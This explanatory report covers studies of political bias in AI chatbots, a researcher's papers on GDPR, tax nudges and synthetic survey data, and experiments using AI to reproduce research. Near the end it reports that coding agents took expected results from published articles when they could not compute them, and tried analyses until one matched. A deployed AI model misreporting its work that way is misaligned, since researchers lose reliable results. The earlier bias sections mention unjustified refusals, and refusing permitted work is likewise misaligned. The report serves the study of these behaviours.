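AI companies now publish their own tests for political bias and report good results. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports a test of the company's models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 graded the replies for problems such as one-sided coverage, personal opinions and unjustified refusals. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 percent lower than those of earlier models. Strongly worded liberal questions led to less neutral replies than strongly worded conservative ones did.

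OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual responses showed any sign of political bias. That figure includes responses unrelated to politics. If one response in 100 were political, one biased response in 10,000 overall would equal one in 100 political responses. The evaluation covered only text, so it does not show whether ChatGPT still refuses to produce right-wing images.

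Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test well suited to finding unequal refusals. The company gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, such as requests for essays for and against a policy. Its own model, Claude, judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Opus 4.1 95, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66. GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with Claude's judgments of even-handedness 92 percent of the time. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting 98.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

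A model can do well on this test and still have a political lean, because it may write equally good essays for both sides on request but favor one when the user doesn't specify a side. Motoki's general essays were meant to capture the second case, and outside tests of it give mixed results.

In the Washington Post's June 2026 test, some models presented both sides despite the 30-word limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 93 percent of its replies, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its replies, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 percent and Grok 4.3 in 40 percent. Even Arya, which the social network Gab promotes as a conservative chatbot, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time.

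Researchers in Sweden got a different result with a larger version of the essay test. Before the country's 2026 election, they had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, using 77 kinds of writing task, including opinion pieces and social media posts. They classified each text as for, against or neutral and compared it with the positions Swedish parties had taken in the campaign. Using real parties to define the political sides avoids the main weakness of Motoki's essay test. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models favored no single party and usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced, while Grok's stood out on migration, crime and gender. Because the political middle in Sweden differs from that in the United States, the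 study does not rule out a lean by American standards.

Two tests from the 2026 American midterm elections show how much a model's answers depend on how it is asked. The research studio Convovo told models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races and not to hedge. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface, which does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

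The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from a Princeton team's test of ChatGPT as people use it. In the last days of the campaign, 160 users in five states asked it election questions from their own accounts, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. Only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. With memory on, the answers moved slightly toward the user's own party.

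## Research on companies, tax and AI as a research tool

Motoki has continued to study companies alongside his work on political bias. The two have begun to overlap, because some of his newer papers are about how far researchers and investors can rely on AI models.

### What a European privacy law cost American companies

In May 2018 the European Union began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies can do with personal data and requires them to protect it. The law also covers companies outside Europe that handle data about people there, so it applied to some American companies and not others. *Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) compares these two groups to see how stricter privacy rules affect a company's value, investment and data breaches.

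Companies exposed to the GDPR lost 0.7 to 1.1 percent of their market value, relative to unexposed companies, in the week the law became enforceable. Slower sales growth explained part of the loss. Afterwards, the exposed companies invested more than the others and became less likely to report a data breach.

Motoki and Pinto estimate that the GDPR kept up to 34 million records from leaking, which would have cost companies between $205 million and $561 million a year, or roughly $6 to $16.50 a record. Subtracting these savings from the shareholders' losses would be a mistake, because share prices already reflect any savings that investors expect. The figure also leaves out the benefit to the people whose data did not leak, whom a privacy law is supposed to protect.

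The study counts reported breaches, so the fall could in theory mean that companies hid more of them. But the GDPR requires companies to notify regulators within 72 hours of a breach that puts people at risk, which should have increased the number of reports.

The fall in market value is harder to attribute to the GDPR. The EU had adopted the law in 2016, so investors had two years to take it into account. If prices fell again in the week enforcement began, either investors learned something new or something else hurt the same companies. Companies exposed to the GDPR tend to do business in Europe, where Italy's political crisis was unsettling markets at the time. Cause and effect are even harder to separate in Motoki's 2016 study of executive pay, because companies chose whether to disclose.

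A field experiment can avoid the problem, because the researchers decide which companies receive the treatment. Motoki, Murgia and Funchal used one to study nudges to companies that had not complied with tax rules. A nudge is an attempt to change behaviour without a new rule or penalty, for instance by sending a reminder. The *Journal of Accounting and Public Policy* had conditionally accepted the paper by July 2026.

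### AI models as financial analysts and survey respondents

Motoki has also worked with Pinto to extend his research on AI bias from political parties to countries. By July 2026 they had revised a paper on country bias in AI financial analysis and resubmitted it to a journal.

In finance, researchers can use real outcomes to check a model for bias. The political studies could not do this, because no fact can settle where an unbiased chatbot should stand on the size of government. If a model makes more optimistic forecasts for one country's companies than for another's, researchers can compare those forecasts with the profits the companies later report. The profits must be reported after the model's training ended, because otherwise its training data may already include them.

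*Large Language Models in Survey Research* (Motoki, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a language model can stand in for survey respondents. It proposes a procedure for generating synthetic answers to surveys about organisations. The model plays a series of personas, and the prompts include "impulse variables" intended to make the answers more varied. The researchers tried the procedure on questions about workplace misconduct that earlier studies had validated. The paper was still under review in July 2026.

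The variation matters because real people with the same age and job still disagree. When GPT-4 answered 200 times as an average American in the 2025 political study, the differences between rounds came from randomness in the model and revealed little about how Americans differ. Separate personas can add some of those differences, but the researchers write the personas, so the amount of variation depends partly on their choices.

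The premise is in tension with Motoki's finding that GPT-4 misstated the average American's views. A model with that problem cannot replace a survey meant to measure an average, but it could still be useful for studying how answers relate to each other. Suppose three employees rate their anger at their manager at 2, 3 and 4 on a seven-point scale, and their own misconduct at 1, 2 and 3. If a model puts every misconduct score one point too high, the average is wrong, but misconduct still rises by one point for each point of anger, as it does in the real answers.

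GPT-4's errors were larger on some of the Pew questions than on others, and uneven errors can distort relationships between variables as well as averages.

Using validated questions also makes the test easier to pass. Researchers have published such questions along with the pattern of answers, and a model may have learned that pattern from its training text. Reproducing that pattern would not show that the model can predict answers to a new questionnaire, where synthetic data would save the most work. A safer use of the model is to try out a draft questionnaire on it before giving the questionnaire to people.

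### Checking published research

Motoki took part in a project, led by Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa, to check published studies. *PaperRepro* (2026), which presents an automated system for this kind of work, reports that the project involved 347 researchers and 110 papers.

The results appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to Saunders, in *Half the Building Is Still Standing (Or, On Nature's SocSci Replication Piece)*, 85 percent of the 2022 and 2023 economics and political science papers the team examined were computationally reproducible, meaning that the original data and code produced the published numbers again. This is a weak test, because code with a mistake will produce the same wrong number every time.

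The rate may also be lower for older research. Saunders notes that the open science movement gained momentum only around 2015, and that many of the strictest transparency rules came after 2018. Researchers who published in 2022 had more reason than earlier ones to keep their data and code working.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment testing whether ChatGPT could take over some of the work of reproducing studies. It cites an average cost of about $365 to reproduce a study in ten leading economics journals. The paper appeared in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Motoki, one of its 272 authors, took part in one of the experiment's seven events and commented on drafts, but was not an organiser or lead writer.

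The events took place between February and November 2024. The organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, usually of three people, and gave each team a paper from a leading social science journal. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors in the code or data, and propose two robustness checks, extra analyses that test whether a finding holds under another reasonable method.

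Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to upload the article, code and data to ChatGPT and follow its guidance, without reading the material themselves. The main models available were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

| Outcome | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
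| Average time for successful teams | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The 37 percent figure is a poor guide to what the models could have done with better tools. The teams worked on papers whose code was in Stata or R, two statistical programs, while ChatGPT's built-in tool ran Python. If the Python tool failed, an AI-led team could run Stata or R on its own computer, but only with code that ChatGPT had supplied. Three of the organisers had reproduced all the results beforehand with minor changes such as correcting file paths. Much of the AI-led teams' difficulty therefore came from doing a fairly simple job through a chat window. Brodeur and colleagues say the result is probably a lower bound on what AI can do.

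The rules also relied on trust, since nobody checked whether the AI-led teams peeked at the files. The organisers offered participants co-authorship regardless of how their team performed, which gave them little reason to cheat but also weakened their incentive to keep going when ChatGPT got stuck.

The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams is more informative about ordinary research, because few researchers would agree not to look at their own data. The teams assisted by ChatGPT did not clearly outperform the human-only teams on any outcome, and they found fewer major errors, which are errors that could affect the paper's claims. After adjustment for differences such as members' seniority, the gap was about one error per team (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 1.7).

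The experiment offers little support for one possible explanation, that people read code less carefully when they also use ChatGPT to read it. Among the assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts found fewer errors, although the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. The human-only teams that used Stata found significantly more major errors than any other group, so working without AI may not be an advantage in every kind of project.

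### What newer coding agents can do

AI models have become much better at running other people's code since 2024. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents, which can run a program, read the error message and try again without human help. They gave the agents 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 93.4 percent of the tasks correctly and got every task right in 78.0 percent of the papers. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1 percent and 35.8 percent.

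Most of the papers' files had practical faults, such as missing software packages or file paths that worked only on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed these in every case. Codex often could not, and it produced no answer for 17.8 percent of the tasks.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 94 percent for Brodeur's human-only teams, because the two studies used different papers. Alizadeh and colleagues also had no human teams and selected results that had come out identically in three manual runs, apart from ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing.

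Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks when they had only the data and code. When they also had the published article, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3 percent and Codex's to 90 percent, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the article instead of reporting that they could not calculate it. The wording of a prompt could also make them more likely to try different analyses until one matched the published result.

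Brodeur's AI-led teams ran a similar risk, since they uploaded the article and an image of the results they were trying to reproduce. Withholding the article would prevent an agent from copying results from it, and the agent can often run the code without it. But some of the errors in Brodeur's experiment were mismatches between an article's description and its code, which an agent can find only by reading both.
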